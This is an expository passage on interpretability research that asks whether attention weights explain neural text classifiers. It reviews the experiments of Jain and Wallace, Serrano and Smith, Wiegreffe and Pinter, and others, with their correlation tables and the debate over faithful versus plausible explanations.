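where Wᵥ and Wₖ are the matrices that produce values and keys, Wₗ is the final layer, q is the query, d is the length of a key, and y is that head's own output. The first term is the effect of the embedding on the token's value, and the second is its effect on the token's weight, which contains the same α(u − y) as the example. Both terms are multiplied by α, so gradients and attention weights should correlate to some extent in a model like this one. Lopardo and colleagues caution that the correlation may not hold in deeper models.

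They also derived an approximate formula for long texts, in which LIME's score for a word is proportional to the difference between αu for the word and αu for the placeholder that replaces it. Both formulas depend on the final layer, which attention weights leave out. In one review, "popular" had the highest attention score, whether they averaged the heads or took the maximum, but no other method ranked it first. Every method gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient×input showed that it counted against a positive rating.

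### How attention differs from the other measures

Another difference is that attention weights don't depend on which output the user wants to explain. If the user asks about "negative" instead of "positive" in the three-token example, the values and contributions all change sign, but the weights remain 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A translation model computes new weights for each word it writes, but at any one step the weights are the same for every word it could choose.

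The attention weights also describe only one step of the computation. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that in a recurrent network with attention, a token can also influence the output through the recurrent state and the memory cell. The other measures start or end at the actual output and cover all of these routes, which is a large part of why Bastings and Filippova argue for using them instead. In the table below, n is the number of tokens, and a gradient computation is one forward and one backward pass.

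| Measure | Sign | What the scores sum to | Depends on a chosen output? | Covers the whole model? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | Never negative | 1, for each query | No | No, one head in one layer | None beyond the model's normal run |
| Gradient norm | Never negative | No fixed total | Yes | Yes | One gradient computation |
| Gradient×input | Positive or negative | No fixed total, except in special cases such as linear models | Yes | Yes | One gradient computation |
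| Integrated gradients | Positive or negative | Output minus output at the baseline | Yes | Yes | 20 to 300 gradient computations, sometimes up to 1,000 |
| LRP | Positive or negative | The output, if the rules preserve the total | Yes | Yes, with a rule for each kind of layer | One forward pass and one special backward pass |
| Deletion | Positive or negative | No fixed total | Yes | Yes | n + 1 forward passes |
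| LIME | Positive or negative | Roughly the output minus the constant β₀, with no guarantee | Yes | Yes, from the outside | Often thousands of forward passes |
| Shapley values | Positive or negative | Output minus the base value | Yes | Yes, from the outside | Outputs for 2ⁿ subsets if exact, fewer with sampling |

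## Attention weights tested against gradients and deletion (2019)

The full stop in the three-token example had the largest attention weight but contributed almost nothing. In 2019 two teams independently measured how often a similar mismatch occurs in trained models. Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and deletion, and tested whether different weights would change the prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set weights to zero and recorded when a classifier changed its decision. Both teams studied networks with one or two attention layers, usually on top of a recurrent network, rather than transformers.

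### Two properties an explanation should have

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, two things should be true:

- The weights should correlate with other measures of feature importance, such as gradients.
- Different weights should produce a different prediction. If they don't, a heatmap of the different weights explains the output as well as the original heatmap does.

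Their models had the same design as the film-review classifier. The main encoder, which feeds the attention layer, was a BiLSTM (a bidirectional recurrent network with memory cells). For contrast, they also used an "averaging" encoder, which transforms each token's embedding separately, so the attention layer takes a weighted average of vectors that each represent a single word. A third encoder, a convolutional network, combines information only from nearby words.

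They trained these models on twelve tasks. In seven, the model sorted texts into two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. Four were question-answering tasks, one on CNN news articles and three from bAbI, a set of short artificial stories. In these four, the question supplies the query. In the last task, SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Jain and Wallace tried the scoring function of Bahdanau and colleagues and the scaled dot product used in transformers. The results were similar, and the figures below are for the first.

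### The rank correlations

For the gradient score, Jain and Wallace took the absolute value of the slope of the output with respect to the word's own entry in the vocabulary vector. Denil and colleagues had shown that this slope equals gradient×input, so the score measures the size of a contribution rather than a sensitivity, although the paper calls it a gradient. For the deletion score, they removed a word, reran the model and measured the total variation distance between the old and new outputs, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. With two classes, this is the absolute change in the probability of either one. Neither score has a sign, so attention's lack of one doesn't count against it in these comparisons.

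They then compared the orderings using Kendall's tau, the share of token pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.4 means that the measures agree on 70% of the pairs, and a tau of 0 means that they agree on half, the average for random orderings. The table shows the mean tau for each task, with a range where the classes or the three bAbI tasks differ.

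| Task | Average length in tokens | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder | Attention and deletion, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 19 | 0.38 to 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.34 |
| Full film reviews | 179 | 0.37 | 0.65 to 0.66 | 0.30 to 0.31 |
| Tweets about drug side effects | 20 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.40 |
| Newsgroup posts, hockey or baseball | 115 | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.65 to 0.66 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
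| News, world or business | 36 | 0.35 to 0.42 | 0.75 to 0.77 | 0.32 to 0.35 |
| Hospital records, diabetes or not | 1,858 | 0.38 to 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38 to 0.44 |
| Hospital records, type of anaemia | 2,188 | 0.42 to 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42 to 0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI questions | 8 to 421 | 0.17 to 0.30 | 0.66 to 0.84 | 0.11 to 0.31 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 14 | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.53 to 0.59 | 0.43 to 0.44 |

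In the version of the paper that Jain and Wallace posted online, the BiLSTM's mean tau was between 0.08 and 0.47 with gradients and between 0.05 and 0.44 with deletion. The averaging encoder's was between 0.48 and 0.84 with gradients. The conference proceedings give −0.02 to 0.49, −0.01 to 0.47 and 0.50 to 0.79 for the same three comparisons. The two versions apparently describe separately trained models, because the BiLSTM's accuracy on the second bAbI task is 0.48 in one and 0.65 in the other. The overall pattern is the same in both, but the figure for any single dataset is not very stable, since the correlation with gradients on that task is 0.17 online and −0.02 in the proceedings.

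The correlation was statistically significant for every document in the hospital records, mainly because the documents are long. Even a weak correlation is significant across 2,000 tokens.

Kendall's tau gives every pair of tokens the same weight, so a text with many irrelevant words can have a low tau just because two measures order those words differently. Jain and Wallace recognised this but gave two reasons to doubt that it explained their results. First, the same noise should affect the comparison between gradients and deletion, yet on average their correlation with each other was about 0.25 higher than that of gradients with attention, and more than 0.2 higher than that of deletion with attention. SNLI was the one exception. Second, the averaging encoder processed the same texts, and its weights agreed with both measures much better.

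These comparisons show that noise can't explain all of the disagreement, but it may explain much of it. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that attention might agree closely with the other measures on only the top few tokens. For this reason, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, considered tau misleading and instead used Pearson correlation, which depends mostly on the largest scores. In their own LSTM models, the mean correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.16 to 0.80. For the hockey and baseball posts it was 0.72, while Jain and Wallace had found a tau of only 0.08 to 0.13. The models were different, but the contrast suggests that much of the disagreement was about words that both methods scored low. Readers of a heatmap look mainly at the dark words, so tau probably understates the agreement they would see. The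 agreement was still far from reliable, and with integrated gradients the Pearson correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.68.

### Why the averaging encoder agrees better

Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, so the scores leave out a word's effect on the weights. They wanted to know how the output would change if a word changed but the attention weights stayed at the values shown in the heatmap.

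With the weights fixed, the gradient scores of the two encoders have different forms. Let uₛ be the number that the final layer derives from the hidden state at position s, as in the three-token example, and let xₜ be the vocabulary entry of the word at position t. In the averaging encoder, xₜ affects only uₜ, so the score is

gₜ = c · αₜ · |∂uₜ/∂xₜ|

where c is the same for every token in the text. The attention weight is a factor of the score. The two orderings can differ only because the last factor varies from word to word, so some of the agreement in the averaging model follows directly from its design.

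In the BiLSTM, every word can affect every hidden state, and the score becomes

gₜ = c · |Σₛ αₛ · ∂uₛ/∂xₜ|

This sum includes the attention weights of all positions. A word with a small weight can have a high score because it influenced the hidden state of a neighbour that received the attention. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing caused the mismatch between weights and scores.

The correlation between attention and deletion was also about 0.375 higher on average for the averaging encoder. Deletion reruns the whole model and lets the attention weights change, so holding them fixed can't fully explain the gap between the encoders. The averaging encoder classified text about as well as the BiLSTM but did much worse on question answering, where word order matters more. A designer who wants attention weights that correspond to words may therefore have to give up some accuracy on such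 tasks.

### Shuffling the weights

Jain and Wallace first tested the second property with random changes. They computed a text's hidden states and attention weights once, then shuffled the weights among the positions 100 times and took the median change in the output. For the film review containing "what a waste of time", the median change was 0.006, so moving the heatmap's shades to randomly chosen words would nearly always have left the rating much the same.

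Every collection of texts contained cases in which one attention weight was large but shuffling the weights hardly changed the output, even though heatmaps of such texts look the most informative. Shuffling did sometimes matter more when a single word held most of the weight, which one might expect because nearly every shuffle moves that weight to another word.

Mohankumar and colleagues later found a likely reason. They measured how similar the hidden states within a text were by averaging the cosine between each hidden state and the mean of them all. This average would be 1 if all the states pointed in the same direction. It was between 0.43 and 0.77 in ordinary LSTM models, and between 0.02 and 0.30 for random vectors. If the hidden states are nearly alike, any weighted average of them is nearly the same vector, so it makes little difference which position has the large weight.

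To test this explanation, they trained LSTMs with a penalty on similar hidden states. Accuracy ranged from 7.7% lower to 6.7% higher than that of the ordinary models, and shuffling the weights now changed the predictions substantially. In one set of reviews, the share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. The insensitivity to shuffling therefore seems to come more from the encoder that Jain and Wallace used than from attention in general. It still undermines the heatmaps from such models, since readers can't learn much about a prediction from a weight if the prediction would have been the same without it.

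### Searching for different weights with the same prediction

Jain and Wallace then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value, or within 0.05 for question answering, which has more possible answers. They left the hidden states and the final layer unchanged. They measured the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when no token has weight in both sets.

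In the film review, the original weights emphasise "waste". The search found a set that emphasises "was" instead, and the rating is still 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words "cannot simultaneously be responsible" for the rating, so it is misleading to present either heatmap as the explanation. For many texts in every dataset, the search found alternative weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum possible. These alternatives were only slightly harder to find when the original weights were high on one word.

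Arithmetic partly explains why very different attention weights can produce nearly the same prediction. In the three-token example, the weights (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and the values (−4, 2, 0.1) give an output of −0.15. Weights of about (0.36, 0.64, 0) give the same output, although the full stop's weight has dropped from 0.5, the highest, to 0. Three weights that must meet only two conditions (they sum to 1 and the output stays the same) can usually vary, and the weights in a review of 179 tokens can vary far more. The limit of 0.01 is also loose when the classifier is already confident. For a review rated 0.01, any weights that produce a rating between 0 and 0.02 pass, including those that make the model even more certain that the review is negative.

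Alternative weights do not always exist, however. The attention layer computes an average, so if one token has a far more extreme value than the rest, no weights on the other tokens can produce an output close to that value. The diabetes task seems to be an example. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction greatly, and the search found only weights similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace conjectured that a few words in the records are almost conclusive evidence of diabetes, and that the prediction falls sharply if the model does not attend to them. When the model predicted no diabetes, very different weights gave about the same prediction, perhaps because no particular word indicates that a disease is absent.

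The search shows that more than one heatmap can be compatible with a prediction, but this doesn't mean the original weights played no part in producing it. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that the model's own scoring function might be unlikely ever to produce the alternative weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the test detaches the weights from the parameters that compute them. A review may also contain several passages that would each justify a negative rating, so two heatmaps could each point to sufficient evidence without showing all of it. Jain and Wallace replied that a model should then highlight all of the evidence, but they accepted that others might be satisfied with part of it.

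### What Jain and Wallace did not claim

*Attention is not Explanation* concludes that attention's ability to make predictions transparent is "at best, questionable", especially when a complex encoder mixes the inputs. This is a weaker claim than the title makes. The proceedings version limits the conclusion further, to recurrent encoders and to transparency in the sense of identifying the inputs responsible for an output.

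Jain and Wallace also said that gradients and deletion are not "ground truth". Both are clearly defined but can be hard to interpret in a non-linear network, so if attention weights disagree with them, the attention weights are not necessarily wrong. They argued that consistently poor agreement with more than one such measure should worry anyone who relies on attention, although other researchers later disputed whether agreement is a fair test at all. Jain and Wallace called how strong the correlation ought to be "admittedly subjective" and set no threshold. A tau of 0.45 could be too low to justify a single medical prediction but high enough for a rough guide to a large collection of texts.

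They tested only a few kinds of attention and left out tasks such as translation, where the output is also text. Their results therefore do not cover the early alignment grids of Bahdanau and colleagues.

### Ranking the inputs to the attention layer

A heatmap of words can be wrong because the attention weight may misrepresent how much a hidden state matters, or because the hidden state may not represent the word displayed beneath the weight. Comparing attention weights with gradients and deletion can't separate these errors, since both methods measure how the original words affect the final output.

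Serrano and Smith tested only for the first error. They asked whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer, whatever those vectors represent, and described this as the lowest standard that attention might be expected to meet. If the weights fail this test, that casts doubt on reading attention as importance, regardless of how hidden states relate to words.

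Serrano and Smith used 24 models, one for each combination of four datasets, two designs and three encoder settings. The datasets were Yahoo Answers questions in ten topics, and film, Amazon and Yelp reviews with five or ten possible ratings. One design had a single attention layer over all the words of a text. The other was hierarchical, with one attention layer that combined words into sentence vectors and a second that combined the sentences. In the hierarchical models, they tested only the second layer. Each design was used with a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder that covered at most two positions to either side, or no encoder, so 16 of the models had encoders.

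To measure a vector's importance, they set its attention weight to zero, divided the remaining weights by their sum so that they again added up to 1, and ran the final layer on the new average. Without the rescaling, the average would shrink towards zero in a way that never happens in training, and the model's response might reflect that rather than the missing vector. The deletion row in the three-token example uses the same calculation. Unlike Jain and Wallace's deletion test, this one does not rerun the encoder, so any information about the removed word that has spread to other hidden states stays there.

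### Removing a single weight

Serrano and Smith first compared the effect of removing the vector with the highest attention weight to that of removing one chosen at random. Removing the highest-weighted vector nearly always changed the output probabilities more. When it didn't, the two effects were usually almost equal, and so were the two weights. But the difference between the weights did not reliably predict the difference between the effects. Even when the weights differed by 0.4, the two effects were often almost the same.

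Serrano and Smith also counted decision flips, cases in which the model's top-ranked class changes. The table gives their percentages for hierarchical models with a recurrent encoder, in which each removed vector represents a sentence.

| Dataset | Only removing the top-weighted sentence flips the decision | Only removing the random sentence does | Either removal does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
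| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| Film reviews | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon reviews | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

Removing the sentence with the highest attention weight changed the model's decision about two to five times as often as removing a random one, so the weights contain information about importance. Yet in 86% to 91% of cases, removing that sentence left the decision unchanged. This is partly because the text can be redundant. A question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it. Serrano and Smith still found the result surprising because these models typically attend over ten or fewer sentences.

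### Removing weights until the decision flips

Single removals can't settle the matter when evidence is redundant, so Serrano and Smith went on to remove vectors one after another, from the top of a ranking downwards, until the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few removals, because it puts the vectors that support the decision first. Finding the smallest possible set would mean trying every subset of the vectors, which is impractical for long texts. They therefore compared four orderings:

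- **Random.** Any informative ranking should do better than this.
- **Attention.** The highest weight goes first.
- **Gradient.** The first to go is the vector whose attention weight has the steepest positive slope, meaning that a little more weight on it would most increase the probability of the predicted class.
- **Gradient×attention.** The order follows the product of that slope and the weight.

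The three-token example shows how the orderings can differ. Its output of −0.15 counts as a "negative" decision, which flips if the output rises above zero. The attention order removes the full stop first, and the output falls to −0.40. Removing "good" next leaves only "not" and an output of −4, so the decision holds until no token is left. The gradient order uses the slope of the "negative" score with respect to each weight, −uᵢ, which is 4 for "not", −2 for "good" and −0.1 for the full stop. Removing "not" first raises the output to 0.81 and flips the decision. The product order also starts with "not". The gradient and product orders have an advantage because they include a sign, which puts the tokens that favour the decision at the top. Attention can give a high rank to a token that counts against the decision, and removing that token strengthens the decision.

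In the trained models with encoders, the attention order often needed fewer removals than the random order, but in many cases clearly more than the two orders that used gradients. In ten of these 16 models, the gradient order found a smaller set than the attention order in over half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient order found the smaller set in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. The product order often did slightly better than the gradient order. These results don't make gradients the correct measure of importance, and Serrano and Smith didn't claim that they do. But a smaller set is enough to show that the attention ranking missed the vectors on which the decision depended most.

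One result in the paper's appendix favours attention. When Serrano and Smith removed only the top item of each ranking, removing attention's flipped the decision more often than removing the gradient's in 14 of the 24 models. The gradient ignores how much weight a vector has, so it can rank first a vector that has strong evidence but almost no weight, and removing that vector changes little. The gradient ranking's advantage must therefore come mainly from texts in which several vectors have to be removed to flip the decision. Removing the top item of the product ranking flipped the decision more often than removing attention's in all 24 models, as one would expect if importance depends on both the weight and the value.

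In many models, the decision changed only after a large fraction of the vectors had been removed, whichever ordering was used. This was most striking in the models with a recurrent encoder and a single attention layer over hundreds of words. Softmax weights usually include a few large ones, which stand out in a heatmap, and a long tail of tiny ones. For many texts, the model kept its decision after every vector with a large weight was removed, and changed it only after many of those with tiny weights were removed too. A short list of words could not have explained such a decision, whichever method was used to choose them.

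### The encoder again

The results depended on the encoder, much as they had in Jain and Wallace's comparisons. Decisions flipped after far fewer removals with the convolutional encoder than with the recurrent one, at least in the models that attended directly to words, and after fewer still with no encoder. Serrano and Smith concluded that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few informative words across many hidden states, so removing some of those states leaves the same evidence in others. Without an encoder, attention ranked importance about as well as the gradient, and sometimes better, although ranking by the product of the two often beat both.

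The comparison is imperfect because the models without encoders also flipped sooner under the random order, so their decisions were less secure to begin with. They were also less accurate. Among models with one attention layer, accuracy on Amazon reviews was 56.6% with a recurrent encoder and 50.2% with no encoder, and on Yahoo Answers it was 75.5% and 72.3%. Still, two teams using different tests both found that attention weights were a better guide to importance when the vectors they were applied to had not mixed information from the whole text. Their agreement makes the finding more credible than either result alone.

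Serrano and Smith pointed out that their flip test suits classification, where decisions are fairly hard to change. In translation or language modelling, where a model chooses among thousands of words, almost any change could flip the output. The test also measures only the evidence for the winning class, although a vector might matter because it supports another class. They warned that attention with several heads, or attention within a single sequence, as in transformers, could behave differently.

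### A noisy predictor

Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" the importance of a model's inputs but is "by no means a fail-safe indicator". This is a weaker criticism than "not explanation" because it concerns how well attention predicts importance on average. Attention did better than chance. The top-weighted sentence was more likely to matter than a random one, and removing inputs in order of attention often flipped decisions sooner than removing them in random order. But a tendency across thousands of texts doesn't guarantee that attention correctly explains any one prediction.

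Nearly all of Jain and Wallace's correlations were positive, which is consistent with the weaker verdict. Serrano and Smith wrote that attention "fails to explain model decisions" when used as a ranking of importance, which is close to what Jain and Wallace had said. The two papers therefore disagree less about the evidence than their best-known phrases suggest. On either account, a reader can reasonably use the weights to choose which sentences of a long document to examine first, then delete those sentences to see whether the prediction changes, but can't rely on the weights alone to justify a single decision.

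## The reply, and what an explanation has to do (2019–2020)

Later in 2019, Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the rank correlations convincing but objected to the argument based on alternative attention weights that give the same prediction. As the double negative in the title suggests, they argued that these experiments had not ruled attention out as an explanation, without claiming to have shown that it is one.

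### Swapped weights and rival explanations

A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with the encoder and the final layer. Jain and Wallace replaced these weights, separately for each text, with numbers that no part of the model had computed. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that this removes the reason for treating attention as an explanation, which is that training led the model to attend to particular tokens. Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights also doesn't show that any single model would assign them across a whole dataset. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the dispute by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), quotes a later paper's stronger claim that a model with manipulated weights "cannot even be regarded as a trained model".

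How much this matters depends on the purpose of the swap. Swapping the weights directly tests whether the output depends on them, given the hidden states, wherever the new weights came from. But Jain and Wallace also treated the alternative heatmap as a rival explanation, and for that purpose the origin of the weights does matter. Their search showed that a large weight on "was" would have given the film review the same rating, but not that a trained model would ever put a large weight there.

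Jain later accepted part of the objection. In *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023), a joint talk looking back on the dispute, he agreed that researchers should study the whole attention model rather than the heatmap. He then asked why, in that case, they show heatmaps of a handful of examples. The question is fair, because a heatmap also separates the weights from the parameters that computed them.

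In their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued against exclusivity, the requirement that a prediction have only one explanation, or a few closely related ones. They wrote that attention scores provide "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", so finding another explanation does not refute the first. They also thought it unsurprising that alternatives exist when a model reduces a long text to a single number. Shuffling the weights changed the output far more often when the model answered questions about CNN articles, which had many possible answers.

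*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reproduces an example from the bAbI stories that shows both the strength and the weakness of this argument. In the story, one sentence says that John travelled to the garden and another says that Sandra did, and the question is where Sandra is. The model puts the most weight on "garden" in Sandra's sentence. The search moves that weight to "garden" in John's sentence, and the answer hardly changes. Wiegreffe and Pinter expected this kind of result, because the hidden states for two occurrences of a word tend to be similar. But someone reading the two heatmaps would see very different reasons for the answer, and only the one based on Sandra's sentence is a good reason.

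Jain replied that several valid causes can exist, but that attention should then indicate which one the model used. Wiegreffe and Pinter had already conceded much of this, writing that exclusivity is a well-defined requirement if an explanation has to identify the inputs responsible for an output. Their argument fully defends only heatmaps offered as a plausible rationale.

### Four other tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests to replace the swaps. They ran the tests on the same kind of LSTM classifier, using six of the two-class tasks from Jain and Wallace's experiments. The table gives the F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last four columns are for a context-free model, which processes each word without access to its neighbours.

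| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, uniform weights | Context-free, uniform weights | Context-free, its own learned weights | Context-free, the LSTM's weights | Context-free, weights from a trained alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, diabetes or not | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Hospital records, type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
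| Sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| News, world or business | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – | – |
| Newsgroup posts, hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – | – |

The simplest test checks whether a task needs attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the LSTM with every attention weight in a text fixed at the same value, so that the attention layer took a plain average. The F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on the news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records. They concluded, "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and dropped the news and newsgroup tasks from the later tests, but kept the film-review sentences as a borderline case.

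A model can still rely on attention for a task that does not require it. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) also compared learned and uniform weights on full film reviews. Accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points when a model was trained with uniform weights from the start, and by 6.3 points when uniform weights replaced the learned ones after training. So the test identifies tasks on which attention is worth studying, but it cannot show whether a particular trained model depends on its weights.

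Training starts from random parameters, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random seed and measured how far their attention weights diverged from the original model's. This gives a baseline for judging Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights, since a large divergence means little if ordinary retraining also produces it. The weights were surprisingly stable on film-review sentences but varied greatly from seed to seed for patients without diabetes, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for these patients are less impressive.

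The same variation can count against attention, because if retraining changes the heatmap but not the prediction, a reader has reason to question what the heatmap explains. Jain and Wiegreffe acknowledged in their talk that high variance between seeds could support this more sceptical interpretation. The test does not distinguish it from the possibility that the retrained models reach the same answer from different words, in which case each heatmap could be accurate for its own model.

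The context-free model has the same design as Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder, except that Wiegreffe and Pinter supplied its attention weights from outside in both training and testing. The LSTM's attention weights helped this model on all four tasks. If those weights were arbitrary, they should have been of no use to a different model without access to context. On the diabetes records, the context-free model scored 0.404 with uniform weights, 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.753 with the LSTM's. With the LSTM's weights, it also did better than an LSTM with uniform weights.

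This is good evidence that the learned weights tend to favour informative words, but weaker evidence that they explain the LSTM, because the test measures how useful the weights are to another model. A person who highlighted the informative words in each record might help the context-free model just as much without knowing anything about the LSTM. The LSTM also computes its weights from the whole text, so the weights may give the context-free model some information from context.

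**A trained alternative.** The last test answers the objection to swapping by training a complete second model, with one set of parameters for all texts. For each text, training minimises

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷᵦ) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ αᵦ)

where ŷ stands for a model's predicted probabilities and α for its attention weights, with a for the alternative model and b for the original. The first term is the total variation distance that Jain and Wallace used, and it keeps the predictions close. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the attention weights move apart. Raising λ puts more emphasis on different weights and less on matching predictions.

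Wiegreffe and Pinter reported such models for all four tasks. The models' attention weights differed from the originals by an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of more than 0.4, out of a maximum of about 0.69, and their F1 scores were as good as the originals'. On full film reviews, a model could reach a divergence of 0.615 and still score 0.905. On the diabetes records, a divergence of 0.646 lowered the score to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that these results confirmed Jain and Wallace's original hypothesis for some tasks, and that they should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention weights.

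They also found that Jain and Wallace's method, which searched for alternative weights separately for each text, exaggerated how much the weights could change without affecting the predictions. A model trained to produce different weights changed the predictions more for the same change in weights. In a film review containing the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", Jain and Wallace's method could move all the weight to a single arbitrary word, whereas the trained model kept weights above 0.1 on several words.

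Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the alternatives' weights to guide the context-free model. On full film reviews, its score fell to 0.700, well below the 0.863 it reached with uniform weights. The diabetes score of 0.503 is less informative, because the alternative model that supplied those weights had already dropped to 0.690. On the anaemia records, the alternative weights worked as well as the originals, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed partly to such records having few decisive words. Those words make it hard for an alternative to move far from the original weights.

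They took the low scores as evidence that ordinary training teaches attention something real about which words matter. That seems right, but the alternative model classified film reviews as well as the original, even though its weights were worse than useless as a guide to individual words. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a trustworthy heatmap, probably because the LSTM mixes information between positions, so the model can put its weight on one word's vector and still use information from another word.

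*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022), a follow-up study, examined hidden states instead of words. It grouped hidden states by the rank of their attention weight, with the top-ranked state from every text in one group, the second-ranked in another, and so on, and estimated how much information each group contained about the model's output. With a bidirectional LSTM and the scoring function of Bahdanau and colleagues, higher-ranked groups consistently tended to contain more information about the output, even when the weights were designed to differ as much as possible from the originals. When the weights were nearly equal, their order was unreliable. These results are averages over a dataset, and a hidden state can contain information about the output that the final layer does not use. Wen and colleagues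 judged that the 2019 reply had weakened the claim that attention is not explanation, but had not shown that attention is explanation.

### Tasks that depend on attention

The tasks in these four tests all take a single text as input. Vashishth and colleagues argued that such tasks had given a misleading picture of attention. They compared them with translation and with tasks that take two texts, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Training with uniform attention weights lowered the accuracy of their single-text models by about half a percentage point on average, and the losses on translation and two-text tasks were much larger.

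| Task | Measure | Learned weights | Uniform weights in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full film reviews | Accuracy, % | 90.7 | 89.9 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | Accuracy, % | 75.7 | 33.9 |
| Questions about CNN articles | Accuracy, % | 63.4 | 32.6 |
| bAbI questions, one supporting fact | Accuracy, % | 96.1 | 51.7 |
| Translation of image captions | BLEU | 31.3 | 20.9 |

Vashishth and colleagues explained the difference by comparing attention to a gate, a part of a network that scales each vector up or down. With a single text, the score of a hidden state depends only on that hidden state and on fixed parameters, so attention does roughly what a gate does. With two texts, the score also depends on the other text. From this, they concluded that the weights in single-text tasks do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. The comparison doesn't establish that, because a gate's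 value is also part of the computation and scaling a token down reduces its influence on the output.

The large losses on two-text tasks are also weaker evidence than they appear. In the sentence-pair model, the second sentence reaches the classifier only through the attention weights. Making them uniform removes that sentence, and accuracy falls to 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would give. This shows that the model can't do the task with half of its input missing, but not that the words with high weights are responsible for the answer. Translation is a fairer test because the average of the source vectors still reaches the decoder, and quality still fell by a third.

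Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three highest-weighted words in a text were relevant to the model's prediction. For both film reviews and bAbI questions, they used 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights. People judged the original weights meaningful in 84% of the reviews and 98.5% of the questions. Shuffling lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 84% on the reviews and from 98% to 24% on the questions. The question-answering model clearly depended on its attention weights, while the review model mostly did not, even though its heatmaps usually looked sensible. In one review, the top words were "great", "too" and "bad", taken from a sentence of praise and a complaint that the film was not available on home video. The weights highlighted evidence for both a positive and a negative rating but did not show which rating each word supported.

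### Faithful or plausible

Much of the dispute came from different ideas of what an explanation has to do. Jain later said that he and Wallace had assumed any explanation must be faithful to the model, but had not made this clear enough. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that other researchers define an explanation as a plausible reconstruction of a decision, much as people justify their actions after the fact. On that definition, a heatmap can explain a decision even if other explanations exist, but evaluating it means asking its readers, which Jain and Wallace had not done.

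Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, imagine a weather model that predicts rain because the god of thunder is angry. If the model does work that way, the explanation is faithful, however implausible, and the designer needs it to fix the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe the opposite case. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation, and assumes that the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may then be worse than any other kind. Attention weights can mislead in this way. Bastings and Filippova note in their summary of the debate that researchers can train a model to put little attention on words it demonstrably relies on.

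Jacovi and Goldberg argued that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. They also argued that an explanation can help people do their work without being faithful. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model decided. By this standard, the ratings Vashishth and colleagues collected are evidence only of plausibility.

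Jacovi and Goldberg also identified the assumptions behind the tests on each side:

- **The prediction assumption.** A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Jain and Wallace relied on this when they treated two different heatmaps for one prediction as a problem.
- **The model assumption.** Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The trained alternatives of Wiegreffe and Pinter count against attention only if this is true.

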